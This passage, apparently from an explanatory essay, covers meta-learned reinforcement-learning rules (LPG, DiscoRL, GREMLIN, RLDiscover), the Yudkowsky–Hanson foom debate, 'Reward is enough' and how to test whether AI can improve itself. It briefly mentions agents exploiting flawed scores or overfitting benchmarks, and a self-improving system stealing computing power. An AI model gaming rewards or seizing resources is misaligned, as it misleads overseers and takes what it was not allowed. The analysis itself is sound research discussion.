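The outer loop corrects this. A small rise in θ′ increases the reward by twice as much, and a small rise in η increases θ′ by 0.3 times as much, so the meta-gradient is 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. If β is 0.5, η rises from 0.2 to 0.5. A new agent that starts at θ = 0.5 now moves to 0.55, and its reward rises to 2.1. A person had to choose to have the outer loop count the 3 points without a discount.

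#### Why the outer loop is expensive

A single update tells us little about a rule, but following its effects through several updates is much harder. After two updates, the effect of η on the weights is

dθ″/dη = (1 + ∂f/∂θ′) · dθ′/dη + ∂f/∂η

In the toy example, the size of an update doesn't depend on θ, so ∂f/∂θ′ is zero and each update adds 0.3. In a neural network, the first update changes the outputs that go into the second. ∂f/∂θ′ then has an entry for every pair of weights, or a trillion entries for a network with a million weights. Xu and colleagues left out ∂f/∂θ′ and counted only the immediate effect of η.

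Software can calculate the exact meta-gradient without listing all those entries, but it has to work backwards through every update, storing or recomputing the intermediate results of each one. Each update already contains a gradient, so the software has to take gradients of gradients. *Scalable Meta-Learning via Mixed-Mode Differentiation* (Kemaev, Calian and colleagues, 2025) reorganised the calculation, cutting its memory use more than tenfold in some cases and its running time by up to 25%. Memory use and running time still grow with the number of updates, so researchers usually work back through only a short stretch of training. This can favour a rule that produces quick gains over one that does better in the long run.

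Xu and colleagues used meta-gradients to adjust two numbers, γ and λ, in the hand-designed algorithm IMPALA while it learned Atari games. γ controls how much later rewards count, and λ controls how much the agent's own estimates count. In one set of tests, IMPALA had a median human-normalised score of 144% with its original γ of 0.99. Changing γ to 0.995 by hand raised the score to 212%, and using meta-gradients to adjust both numbers raised it to 293%.

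### Learned Policy Gradient

Later projects had the machine work out more of the rule. *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues, 2021) searched through possible formulas for the loss. Starting from scratch on simple tasks, the search arrived at temporal-difference learning, which corrects each estimate using the next one and is also used by DQN.

In Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), the rule is a neural network and η denotes its weights. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh et al., 2020) aimed to have the outer loop find both what an agent should predict and how it should use the predictions. In DQN, people had chosen both.

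An LPG agent outputs a probability for each action and a list y of 30 numbers with no preset meaning. The rule network processes 20 steps of experience, from last to first. For each step it takes in the reward, γ, whether the episode ended, the probability of the chosen action, and y before and after the step. It outputs a number π̂ for how strongly to raise or lower that action's probability, and a target ŷ for the list. The agent's weights then move in the direction

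π̂ · ∇log π(a|s) − α · ∇D(y, ŷ)

The symbol ∇ marks the direction in which a quantity rises fastest, D measures the mismatch between y and ŷ, and α sets how much the predictions count. The outer loop moves η in the direction

∇log π_N(a|s) · G

where π_N is the agent's policy after N updates, G is the return it earns, and ∇ now refers to changes in η. This adjusts the rule so that the agents it trains become more likely to take actions that led to high returns. Because of limited memory, Oh and colleagues worked back through only five updates at a time.

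The rule never receives the agent's observations or the identity of its actions, so it can train agents with any kind of screen or controls. People chose the rule's inputs and the general form of the update, but the 30 numbers could come to represent anything, and at first they had no effect on behaviour.

#### Fifteen toy environments

Oh and colleagues trained the rule on 15 small environments. Five were grids with objects in fixed places, five were grids with objects in random places, and five were chains of up to 50 steps in which the first choice decided the reward at the end. They ran 960 agents in parallel for about 10 billion steps in total, which took around a day on a 16-core machine.

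After training, some of the 30 numbers were high near rewards and faded with distance, much like the values on the five-by-five board. A small separate network could recover the true values from these numbers almost as accurately as from a standard method's estimates. It could also recover values for lower discount rates, which the standard method's single estimate couldn't provide. So the outer loop had found its own version of value estimates. The rule did much worse when the researchers gave it ordinary value estimates and let it learn only how to change the policy.

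They then used LPG to train new agents on Atari. These agents beat the human reference score on 14 of 57 games, although the rule was learned in environments far simpler than any Atari game. LPG did worse overall than A2C, a standard hand-designed algorithm, but beat it on a few games, such as Tutankham. In Yars' Revenge, the agents stopped improving too early.

The researchers chose the final version of the rule and its settings by its scores on two Atari games, Breakout and Boxing, so Atari wasn't entirely new to the project. People still have to choose settings such as the learning rate for new environments.

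Rules trained on more toy environments did better on Atari, and adding the chains helped a lot. Jackson, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design*, partly automated the choice of environments. Their method picks grid worlds where the current rule scores furthest below a reference algorithm. The resulting rule did significantly better than LPG on Atari, even though it had also trained only on grid worlds.

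### DiscoRL

At Google DeepMind, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) took the approach much further with DiscoRL. They trained hundreds of agents in parallel, each in its own environment, with one shared rule network. The network started with random weights, so at first the agents learned nothing useful from it. The outer loop measured how well the agents did and used the meta-gradient to improve the network. The memory savings from Kemaev and colleagues' method helped make it possible to run so many agents at once.

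As in LPG, the agents make predictions with no preset meaning. The researchers found that some of these predicted large rewards, and others predicted how varied the agent's own choices would soon be. But DiscoRL still uses some human concepts. The released version also has an ordinary value estimate, stored with a form of the twohot encoding that DreamerV3 uses.

The researchers first trained a rule called Disco57 on the 57 Atari games and tested it on two collections outside its training set, Procgen and DMLab. They then added both collections to the training set to produce Disco103. They tested both rules on the survival game Crafter, the dungeon game NetHack and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, none of which were in either training set.

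Oh and colleagues report that DiscoRL beat or matched the best existing algorithms on several of these benchmarks. It worked with very different observations and actions, and with agents that had more weights and more practice than those in the search. The rule therefore transfers to new games, but each game still needs a new network that has to learn its skills from the start.

Performance also improved as the training environments became more numerous, varied and complex, and as total practice increased. Going from 57 to 103 environments changed several of these factors at once, so that comparison can't isolate the effect of variety.

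### Tests outside DeepMind

People designed all 103 of those environments. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) tested whether a computer could generate them instead. Its games are made of neural networks with random weights. One network determines what happens after each action, and two others determine the reward. Gaspard ran a standard algorithm on many such games and kept 16 in which learning worked better than simple habits such as always pressing the same button. Gaspard then used DiscoRL's procedure to train a new rule on these games, at a much smaller scale.

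Agents trained with the new rule did better than agents trained with its random starting version on all 26 games tested. Six of those games were made by people, and Gaspard also tried Disco103 and DQN on them:

| Average score | Random rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
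| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

GREMLIN's rule was also unreliable. In Space Invaders, three of its five agents scored above 270, while the other two scored 19 and 34.

DQN beat Disco103 on four of the six games, which is surprising for a much older algorithm. But Gaspard used small networks that took the console's memory as input and trained them for only 4 million steps, while DiscoRL's developers had trained larger agents from images. The result shows that Disco103 isn't a safe replacement for hand-written rules in every setting, but it doesn't contradict the results on larger benchmarks.

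*Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) examined how Disco103 works while an agent is learning. The rule's weights η stay fixed, but it has a memory that carries over from one update to the next. On a simple catching game, the rule worked when Luo multiplied the rewards by anything from 0.001 to 1,000, but only from 1 to 1,000 when Luo kept wiping the memory. The rule can therefore adjust to the scale of an agent's rewards without changing its weights, somewhat as AdA adjusts to a new task.

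Luo also reversed the game's controls halfway through training. DQN recovered slightly faster than agents using Disco103 when both had equal-sized stores of old experience. Agents using Disco103 recovered faster when DQN had a larger store, but that comparison was misleading because most of the experience in DQN's store came from before the change.

DiscoRL's search also used agents that learned alone. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (Luo and Li, 2026) found that agents trained with Disco103 worked better with unfamiliar partners in a cooperative cooking game than agents trained with a standard method. In short navigation runs, however, the team improved while the Disco103 agent itself became slightly worse.

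### Other ways to find a rule

The search for a rule doesn't have to use meta-gradients. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, compared several methods on different parts of the learning process:

| Method | How it works | Extra practice for agents | Can people read the rule? | Handles many inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box learning | Adjusts a rule network by evolution or meta-gradients | A lot | No | Best |
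| Distillation | Trains a second network to copy the first | None | No | Well |
| Symbolic distillation | Looks for a formula that copies the network | None | Partly | Badly |
| Language-model proposals | A language model rewrites a known algorithm, receives its scores and tries again | Little | Yes | Moderately |

The evolution method makes many copies of the rule with small random changes, trains agents with each copy, and moves η towards the changes that earned more reward. This avoids calculating backwards through training, which takes a lot of compute, but it requires a great many training runs. A language model needs only tens of attempts because its proposals are usually sensible.

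The best method depended on what the rule had to do. When the methods were tested on the penalty that stops PPO from changing a policy too much in one update, the language model's versions performed worst on the tasks used in the search but best on new ones, probably because they stayed close to PPO. The language model also did best at designing a simple optimiser, the part that turns gradients into weight changes.

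It failed badly with OPEN, an optimiser that takes in many more signals, such as how long training has run and how inactive each unit is. Many of its proposals caused errors. It did better with a version of OPEN that has a memory, but its best proposal was nearly the same as Adam, the standard optimiser it had started from. Goldie and colleagues couldn't try it on LPG because there was no suitable hand-written algorithm to start from.

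The language model therefore depended heavily on earlier human work. It also benefited from settings the researchers tuned for each environment, including the new ones. Copying a learned rule into another network of the same size sometimes improved the rule's performance on new tasks, with little downside. Because the searches were expensive, the researchers ran each one only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

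The language model was OpenAI's o3-mini, which is now old. *RLDiscover* (Li, Ge et al., 2026), a more recent project, uses a language model to rewrite up to five parts of three standard algorithms, SAC, PPO and DQN. The search first changes one part at a time and then several together, and later prompts include notes on what worked. Most candidates get only a short training run, while the five best are trained in full with three random seeds.

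The rewritten algorithms did better on all 26 combinations of task and algorithm, with median gains of 40% for SAC, 84% for PPO and 32% for DQN. But much of the improvement came from starting with weak code. On a task where a simulated cheetah runs, the search raised SAC's score from 302 to 647, while a good open-source version scored 713 unchanged. When Li and colleagues started from strong open-source code on nine tasks, the median gain was only 2.6%.

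Chance also affects these figures. On one robot-arm task, the new algorithm raised the average score 141-fold, but it succeeded in only one of its three runs, which scored 2.9, 2,887 and 3.9.

*Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) reports that language models wrote complete training procedures without a preset actor and critic or temporal-difference learning, and that these procedures achieved competitive results.

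### How close this is to self-improvement

This work shows that a machine can improve a learning procedure. Gaspard's experiment is close to the test described in the first section, and the new rule passed it. But beating a random rule is easy. DiscoRL's results are stronger evidence because its rule also beat or matched good rules that people wrote.

DiscoRL is still some way from recursive self-improvement, because its agents don't take part in designing the learning rule. Each agent plays its game and supplies data for the meta-gradient, but it has no action that changes η, and becoming excellent at Breakout doesn't make it better at designing learning rules. People choose the environments, the measure of success and the method that updates η. As Oh and colleagues predicted in their work on LPG, a researcher's job could shift from writing algorithms to building good sets of environments.

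A better rule doesn't automatically improve the search for the next one. In LPG, the outer loop used A2C to update the rule, and the finished rule then beat A2C on most of the toy environments. Oh and colleagues point out that the outer loop could use any RL algorithm, so the new rule could replace A2C in another search, but they kept A2C. The new rule might not help there, since improving a rule network is a very different task from collecting objects on a grid.

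Language models offer a more direct route to self-improvement, because RL is part of their own training. A language model could find a better RL algorithm, which could then train a model that is better at finding algorithms. But Goldie et al. and Li et al. tested their algorithms on games and simulated control tasks, so their results don't show that any of the algorithms would improve language model training.

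In *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022) tried to remove the human-designed outer loop. They built a network that can change all of its own weights, including the weights that determine how it changes later. A simple program keeps many versions of the network and gives more running time to those that earn more reward.

When the network had to balance a pole, this method worked faster than making random changes and keeping the best. That suggests the network had become better at changing itself, which is a small instance of what recursive self-improvement requires. But it balanced the pole for only about 100 steps, and on an easier task with two levers, random changes worked just as well. People wrote the program that shares out running time, and Kirsch and Schmidhuber leave open whether that program is really a very simple outer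 loop.

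## Whether breadth is evidence that AI can improve itself

DiscoRL and the language models that rewrote PPO and DQN worked directly on learning methods. An older argument for self-improving AI is less direct and starts from how many different things deep RL agents have learned. The computer scientist Aaronson, for example, wrote that it had once been far from obvious that deep learning and RL would work on so many kinds of problem, and that "intellectual honesty requires updating" now that they do. Aaronson was writing about the risks of AI in general. Applied to self-improvement, the argument has four steps:

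1. Simple learning methods can learn many different tasks.
2. AI research is a task of the kind they can learn.
3. A system that is good at AI research can build a better successor.
4. Self-improving AI is therefore feasible.

There is good evidence that simple methods can learn many tasks, but most of it, such as DreamerV3's results, concerns algorithm reuse. That could in principle be enough for AI research, if people trained a new network in an environment that scores research. But DreamerV3 needed 100 million steps in Minecraft, and in AI research one step may be an entire training run. Unless practice comes to require far less compute, the agent will have to transfer most of its skill from elsewhere. The evidence for transfer is much weaker for agents trained from scratch than for language models, which start with a great deal of human knowledge.

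For an agent to build a better successor, its discoveries have to transfer to the new system, rather than its own skill. A learning rule that works in small experiments has to work in a much larger system and make that system better at research as well as at the tests used to find the rule. Nobody has shown that DiscoRL's rule does this.

### AlphaGo Zero and the foom debate

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson began arguing in 2008 about "foom", a scenario in which one AI improves itself so fast that it becomes far more capable than everything else within weeks or hours. Yudkowsky thought this likely, while Hanson expected AI to improve through the combined work of many firms and systems, with none far ahead of the rest.

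Yudkowsky's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* counted AlphaGo Zero, when it appeared in 2017, as evidence against Hanson's position for three reasons. The program surpassed the best human players after three days of playing itself, without using the Go knowledge people had built up over centuries. One laboratory built it from a simple design, without components from a wide market of suppliers. And in about two years, Go programs had gone from being far too weak to beat a professional to being far stronger than any human.

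Yudkowsky added that most of the earlier argument for foom had been about self-improvement, and that Go showed "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM". The progress came from people improving and simplifying the program's design. AlphaGo Zero is therefore evidence about how fast AI can advance when people find a better method, but it isn't an example of AI finding one. Yudkowsky also said that AlphaGo isn't a general AI, but thought we could learn something from even a narrow system about how quickly abilities can grow.

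Hanson replied that success in one narrow domain is weak evidence of how many tools general intelligence needs. Computer science already had many simple, general tools that beat people at particular jobs, such as sorting lists or fitting a line to data. AlphaGo Zero added one more, and Hanson saw no reason to think it was the last one needed, or close to it. Most useful software combines many simple tools in complicated ways, and managing that complexity is usually harder than finding the tools.

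Hanson also argued that large leaps are less surprising in narrow products than in broad ones. One firm may suddenly make a much better washing machine, but an economy grows steadily because it averages over thousands of products. A Go program is about as broad as a single product, while an AI that could do most human work would be closer in breadth to a national economy. Hanson invited believers in foom to collect data on many software projects and show that some kinds of AI combine broad use with sudden large gains.

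The comparison with sorting understates how general AlphaGo Zero's method is. The same method learned chess and shogi with few changes, and MuZero extended it to Atari games. But all these games have clear scores and are easy to practice, so they leave Hanson's question about the number of tools mostly unanswered.

Hanson accepted that an economy with advanced AI could grow much faster than today's, partly because AI systems would help to improve one another. The two mainly disagreed about whether a single system could get far ahead of the rest, so self-improving AI could be feasible even if Hanson was right about foom.

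### Whose predictions held up

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a blog post from 2023, went through some 700 pages of the debate looking for predictions that later events could test. It judged them as follows:

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Closer to events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc, a hand-built database of facts, a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Will AI arrive before computer copies of human brains? | Yes | Slightly more likely not | Yudkowsky |
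| Can AI systems easily reuse what other systems have learned? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Do improvements in one AI project help others much? | No | Yes | Hanson |
| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |
| Can a good design replace most human knowledge? | Yes | No | Unclear |
| Will a few big insights be enough? | Yes | No | Depends on the reading |

The post puts Hanson slightly ahead overall. Some commenters disagreed. One would have given Yudkowsky the point about reuse, because laboratories mostly retrain their systems and throw the old ones away. That commenter also gave Yudkowsky a clear advantage on the generality of AI designs, and Hanson a clear advantage on the importance of computing power and large investments.

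AlphaGo Zero is the most direct evidence on the question about human knowledge, and it favours Yudkowsky. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* contrasts it with GPT-4, a language model. Language models learn from a large share of everything people have written and are far more general than any Go program, so the most general systems did not become general by discarding human knowledge. The contrast still holds for GPT-6 Astra.

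The result on computing power matters more for self-improvement. The post reports that the computation used in machine learning doubled about every six months between 2012 and 2020, and that this growth was nearly always important to the gains. If better AI usually needs more hardware, a self-improving system can't get very far overnight by rewriting its code. It would also have to buy, build or steal computing power. This makes foom less likely, but slower self-improvement could still happen.

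Yudkowsky later said that AI had become general with even simpler designs than expected, and that systems might reach human level and beyond through scaling alone, without improving themselves. This weakens the argument from breadth, because if people can get broad abilities by enlarging simple systems, we should see broad abilities whether or not AI is good at improving AI.

### Reward is enough

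*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) made a much more ambitious claim for reinforcement learning. Its hypothesis is that intelligence and its abilities can be understood as serving one purpose, maximising reward. All four researchers worked at DeepMind, and David Silver had been the first author of the AlphaGo Zero paper.

Silver and colleagues describe an agent that gets one point for every round pebble it collects. It can collect a few just by recognising pebbles and picking them up, but to collect as many as possible, it may have to understand tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help, invent new machinery or run a company. Maximising even a simple reward can require almost any ability if the world is complicated enough. By the same reasoning, it could require AI research, since better AI would collect more pebbles, although Silver and colleagues don't make this argument.

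The main example from existing systems in "Reward is Enough" is Go. Earlier researchers had studied openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems. AlphaZero received a reward only at the end of each game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and became good at all of these together. With the same method, it developed a different set of skills in chess.

"Reward is enough" makes two claims that need different evidence. The first is that an agent needs many abilities to get the most reward in a rich environment. This is close to true by definition, because an agent that lacks an ability the environment requires won't get the most reward. The second is a conjecture that powerful RL agents will learn those abilities in practice. The first claim can hold without the second. In Montezuma's Revenge, for example, a high score requires exploration that DQN never learned. Silver and colleagues acknowledge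 that they offer no guarantee about how much experience an agent would need.

Their evidence also only partly fits their conjecture. They expect general intelligence to come from one agent pursuing one reward through a long and varied life, but their examples are separate agents for Go, chess, Atari games and robot gripping, each in its own small environment. They acknowledge that these environments are far narrower than the natural world.

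"Reward is Enough" argues that a fixed collection of recordings is unlikely to be enough for intelligence, because it mostly contains solutions to problems that have already been solved. A large set of recordings of squirrels gathering nuts would hardly teach an agent to build a nut-harvesting machine. Similarly, a system that has read every published paper on AI may be able to repeat known methods, but it would probably have to run experiments and learn from the results to get well beyond those methods.

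#### One number for every goal

*Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) objects to using a single number as the reward. Silver and colleagues hold that one number can represent several goals, for example as a weighted sum, and they treat methods that keep goals separate as solutions to special cases. The reply argues that the single-number reward is the special case and that keeping goals separate is the more general approach.

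A small example shows what can go wrong with weights. Suppose an AI laboratory wants its next system to be both capable and safe, and has three candidates:

| Candidate | Capability | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 |

With equal weights, A and B score 5 and C scores 4. With any other weights, either A or B scores more than 5, and C still scores 4. No weighted sum therefore selects C, the balanced candidate, although it may be the only one the laboratory would accept. A different formula, such as taking the lower of the two scores, would select C and still produce a single number. But someone has to know the right formula before training starts, and researchers often discover what they care about only when they see the results.

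### Can reinforcement learning design its own agents?

In *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, Alexander points out that *Reward is enough* does not discuss the ability to design RL agents. People can design them, so an AI that can do everything people can do must be able to as well. Alexander means design in the ordinary sense of writing an agent's code. An agent that updates its own weights has not designed an agent, just as a person changed by reading a book has not designed a human being.

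Alexander combines this question with another one, which is whether people can design RL agents good enough to lead to general intelligence. The answers can go together in four ways:

| Can RL learn to design RL agents? | Can people design good enough RL agents? | What follows, according to Alexander |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Strong evidence for the conjecture in *Reward is enough* |
| Yes | No | RL is not a practical route to general intelligence for people |
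| No | Yes | RL cannot lead to general intelligence, because it misses an ability that people have |
| No | No | RL is not a practical route to general intelligence for people |

We can't tell from the breadth of the Atari and Minecraft results whether RL can learn to design agents. Even if it can't, people could still design agents that learn every game, drive cars and control robots.

Alexander's conclusion doesn't follow if RL can learn to design agents but people can't design good enough ones. People might be able to build a mediocre agent that designs a slightly better one, which designs a better one still. This recursive self-improvement could reach a level that people couldn't reach directly, but only if people could build a first agent good enough to do useful design work.

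#### An environment that rewards good designs

Testing one ability at a time can't settle the matter, in Alexander's view. If RL agents can learn chess, they should also be able to design agents that learn chess, then to design agents that design such agents, and so on without end. Alexander proposes an environment that might short-circuit this. It repeats four steps:

1. It picks a number k and asks the agent to design a child agent in exactly k keystrokes.
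2. The agent types the child's code, with a proof that the code always produces an action and never runs forever.
3. A function f measures how good the child is.
4. The agent receives f(child) as its reward, or −1 if the code or the proof is invalid.

The environment fixes the number of keystrokes because the agent could otherwise collect easy rewards. If a trivial child takes 10 keystrokes and earns 1 point, while a better one takes 100 and earns 2, the agent could use 100 keystrokes to earn 10 points from trivial children or 2 from the better one. The proof is necessary because the environment could get stuck measuring a child that runs forever.

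The hard part is choosing f. Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence can't be computed, and any substitute, such as an average over benchmarks, gives the parent a reason to design children that do well only on those benchmarks. Alexander also points out that an agent with a high average across environments may still do badly in this particular one. If a good average guaranteed success here, the conjecture in *Reward is enough* would be trivially true. The main weakness of the argument from breadth is that AI research is one task, and we can't tell from an agent's average over other tasks how it will do on that one.

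Alexander suggested trying the environment with existing agents and an approximate measure, but doubted that those agents would design good children. An algorithm such as DQN, which starts by typing at random, would very rarely produce a working program with a valid proof. DiscoRL is a partial answer to Alexander's question, since a machine found a good learning rule by following reward, but the machine did not write an agent's code.

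Alexander considers it cheating to count indirect help. In his view, if RL led to a better computer chip, and the chip helped people build general intelligence, RL would deserve no more credit than the inventor of the sail does for the discovery of America. This standard is reasonable for judging whether RL alone is enough to build general intelligence, but it is too strict for self-improvement, because an AI that designs better chips may well speed up the development of its successor.

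### Is AI research like the tasks that agents have learned?

In games like Pong, an agent gets a reward within seconds, playing again takes little compute, and nobody disputes the score. In AI research, feedback can be slow, experiments can take a lot of compute, and researchers can disagree about the results.

The reward can be slow because a change to a training method may need days or weeks of training before its effect is clear. Judging a new idea can take much longer. When Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who writes about AI, interviewed the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson, they discussed how checking the value of a conceptual breakthrough can take a century.

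Random variation makes the reward costly. Suppose a new learning rule raises the average score by 2 points, while scores from repeated runs of the same rule typically vary by about 10 points (one standard deviation). With n runs of each rule, the uncertainty in the difference between their averages is

10 × √(2/n)

To bring this down to 1 point, so that a 2-point gain stands out, a researcher needs 200 runs of each rule. At DreamerV3's 7.7 days per Atari game, the 400 runs would take one graphics processor more than eight years. From all these runs, an agent would learn only whether one rule was slightly better than the other, while an agent playing Pong gets a useful reward every few seconds.

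Researchers don't agree on how to measure progress towards general ability, so the choice of reward is also open to dispute. An agent can exploit a flawed score, as Salesforce's summarising program did.

#### The case that research is easy to score

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, argues that AI research is nevertheless a good fit for current systems. AI has recently solved many famous mathematics problems, mostly well-defined ones whose answers a computer or an expert can check. Some mathematicians reply that the deeper purpose of mathematics is to find new concepts and ask better questions. Patel accepts this for mathematics but thinks AI research has the opposite priorities, because a laboratory mainly wants to know whether a new method trains a better model and may not care why.

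Patel thinks AI research also rewards persistence and the ability to combine known ideas, which are strengths of current models. Patel cites the AI researcher Sholto Douglas's opinion that people could have invented the transformer two years before it appeared in 2017, since many researchers had already identified attention, its central mechanism, as useful. If much of the remaining progress also depends on combining known ideas, a system that tries thousands of sensible combinations could make a lot of it.

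Cindy Wu objected to the essay, arguing that defining a good metric is most of the work of building general AI and that Patel had skipped over it. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) answers with a list of possible metrics. One is loss on held-out text, meaning how badly a model predicts writing it did not train on. Others are how fast a system masters a video game it has never seen, how many open mathematical problems it solves, and whether a system that knows only what people had written by 1700 can work out general relativity.

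Held-out loss is the best of these as a training reward because it is exact, hard to dispute and available during training. Patel is right that it has guided a great deal of progress. But it measures how well a model predicts text, and a model can get better at that without getting as much better at research.

The best models already learn ARC-AGI-3's unseen video games faster than people do, but none met the standard for an employee in Hong's tests. If a laboratory had used unseen games as its only reward, its models would have reached the top of the scale while still lacking important abilities.

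Patel's better answer is that good learning methods tend to help almost everywhere. Researchers first tested the transformer on translation, and it later worked for general text and images. The methods behind reasoning models began with school mathematics and simple programs. If real improvements usually show up on many metrics, a research agent could check a discovery against several of them, including some it had not optimised. That would make the score harder to game, but it would also raise the cost of each experiment.

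Patel also commissioned a study that found that better data contributed more to progress in pretraining between 2019 and 2026 than better network designs did. The data improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and generated more of it artificially. People do this work without expert knowledge of the subjects in the data, so a system that is good only at machine learning might be able to do it too.

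AI research probably includes some tasks that resemble games and others that don't. Speeding up a program or lowering a model's loss produces a clear score, often fairly quickly. There is no clear or quick score for choosing which problem matters, or for judging whether a result from a small model will hold for a large one. AI systems can already help a great deal with the well-defined tasks, but the argument from breadth assumes that they can learn enough of the others to replace the people who do them.

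### How much breadth should count

Bayes' rule gives a way to put a number on the strength of evidence. Let F be the claim that AI systems could take over AI research and keep producing better successors. Let B be the observation that simple learning methods work on many tasks. Suppose that someone starts out thinking F is as likely as not, expects B with probability 0.9 if F is true, and expects it with probability 0.6 if F is false. These numbers are only an illustration. After observing B, the probability of F should be

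P(F given B) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 60%

Breadth is evidence for F here, but it only raises the probability from 50% to 60%, because it multiplies the odds by the ratio of 0.9 to 0.6, or 1.5. The ratio is small because breadth would be quite likely even if AI could never take over its own research. People are good at designing algorithms, and they have mostly tested them on tasks that give quick rewards and are easy to practice.

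A failure to find breadth would have been stronger evidence. If the probability that every new game needed a new algorithm was 0.1 if F is true and 0.4 if F is false, observing this would have lowered the probability of F from 50% to 20%. The successes of deep RL removed a serious reason to doubt F, which is some justification for taking them seriously, but they aren't by themselves a strong reason to believe F.

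The starting probability also matters, since someone who initially gave F a 10% chance would move only to about 14%. Yudkowsky and Hanson could therefore have disagreed about the future even if they had agreed on how strong the evidence from AlphaGo Zero was. They disagreed about its strength as well. Yudkowsky thought such a result would be surprising if Hanson's picture of AI were right, while Hanson thought an occasional leap in a narrow field was normal.

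Results on different benchmarks are not independent, so it is easy to count the same evidence many times. Ten independent results that each multiplied the odds of F by 1.5 would raise its probability from 50% to 98%. But once an algorithm has learned 50 Atari games, it will probably succeed on several more whether or not F is true. If the probability of that success is 0.95 when F is true and 0.90 when it is false, success raises the probability of F from 60% to only about 61%. Selection weakens the evidence further, because researchers are more likely to publish the benchmarks on which their algorithm did well.

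Some forecasters expect AI to become extremely good at games but doubt that it will soon take over other work. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil expects AI to be able to beat any video game on Steam, the largest online games shop, by next year. Erdil nevertheless gives a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, the other speaker, puts that chance above 50%. Expecting AI to beat every game is consistent with either estimate.

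### What would be stronger evidence

Success on another hundred games would be weak evidence that AI can improve itself, because it would be unsurprising even if AI could not improve itself. A better test would use tasks that are difficult in the same ways as research, with late rewards, few attempts, and a measure of success that the agent can't see while it works.

For example, researchers could train a system on many small machine-learning problems and hold back a whole family of them, such as all those involving one type of network. The system would then have to improve a training method in the held-back family with a budget of, say, 20 runs. Other people would choose the final tests afterwards, so neither the system nor its designers could tune for them. The researchers would compare the system with human experts and a simple random search, giving all three the same amount of computation.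 Without the random search, a good result might only show that the problem was easy or that the old method was poor, as with much of RLDiscover's improvement.

Suppose such a system would have a 50% chance of matching the experts if F is true and a 5% chance if F is false. A match would then multiply the odds of F by 10, raising its probability from 60% to about 94%. A failure would lower it only to about 44%, since a first attempt could easily fail even if F is true.

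This would still test only whether the system can do research. To test whether it can build a better successor, the researchers would have to train a new system using its discoveries, then give the new system a fresh set of held-back problems and the same budget. If the new system did better than one trained with the old methods, the first system's work would have improved its successor's ability to do research. Testing an agent on more games can't show whether it can do this.

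## What self-improvement requires beyond breadth

To build a better successor, a system needs a mechanism for making changes and a standard for deciding which changes to keep. In *Generalized Agent Iteration*, Yuan (2026) asks whether the mechanism is part of the agent and whether the standard comes from outside the agent.

Yuan starts from generalised policy iteration, the usual textbook picture of RL. On the five-by-five board, the agent estimates how good each square is under its current policy, shifts towards moves that lead to better squares, and repeats. The update rule and the rewards are both outside the agent. Yuan treats recursive self-improvement as another case of this cycle, in which the agent contains the mechanism that improves it. Yuan then classifies a system as anchored, a case of goal drift, or fully self-referential, depending on where the standard for judging improvement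 comes from.

The two questions separate some familiar kinds of system:

| System | Is the improving mechanism part of the agent? | Does the standard come from outside? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RL on the small board | No, people wrote the update rule | Yes, the board gives the rewards |
| Self-play in Go | No, the training procedure never changes | Yes, the rules decide who won |
| AI research agent that improves other systems | No | Yes, if people set the tests |
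| AI research agent that rewrites its own code | Yes, at least in part | Yes, if it can't alter the tests |
| Language model that trains on attempts it has graded itself | No | No |

Self-play is the least obvious of these, because the agent supplies its own opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that only had to beat its previous version could switch from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, winning every time without getting any better. Go programs have made real progress through self-play, but developers still test them against other opponents to confirm that they are improving.

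None of the answers depends on how many tasks a system can do. The answers are the same for DreamerV3, which handles more than 150 tasks, as for the agent on the small board. DiscoRL's agents don't contain the mechanism that improves their learning rule either.

### Systems that produce their own practice

An agent that could set its own tasks and rewards would need less preparation by people. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, the successor to its instruction-following game agent, is a Gemini language model trained to play 3D games from the screen with a keyboard and mouse. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes how the agent practises in an unfamiliar game. One Gemini model proposes tasks, SIMA 2 attempts them, and another Gemini model scores the attempts. Google's Genie 3 model can also generate the game itself, as an explorable world, from a text description.

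The SIMA Team reports that the agent learned new skills "from scratch" in this way, but it had already learned from human play, since recordings of people make up most of SIMA 2's original training data. People also built the training procedure, so the mechanism that improves the agent is outside it. A separate model judges whether SIMA 2 has succeeded, and if that model mistakes a failure for a success, SIMA 2 will learn the failed behaviour.

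#### Building environments from existing games

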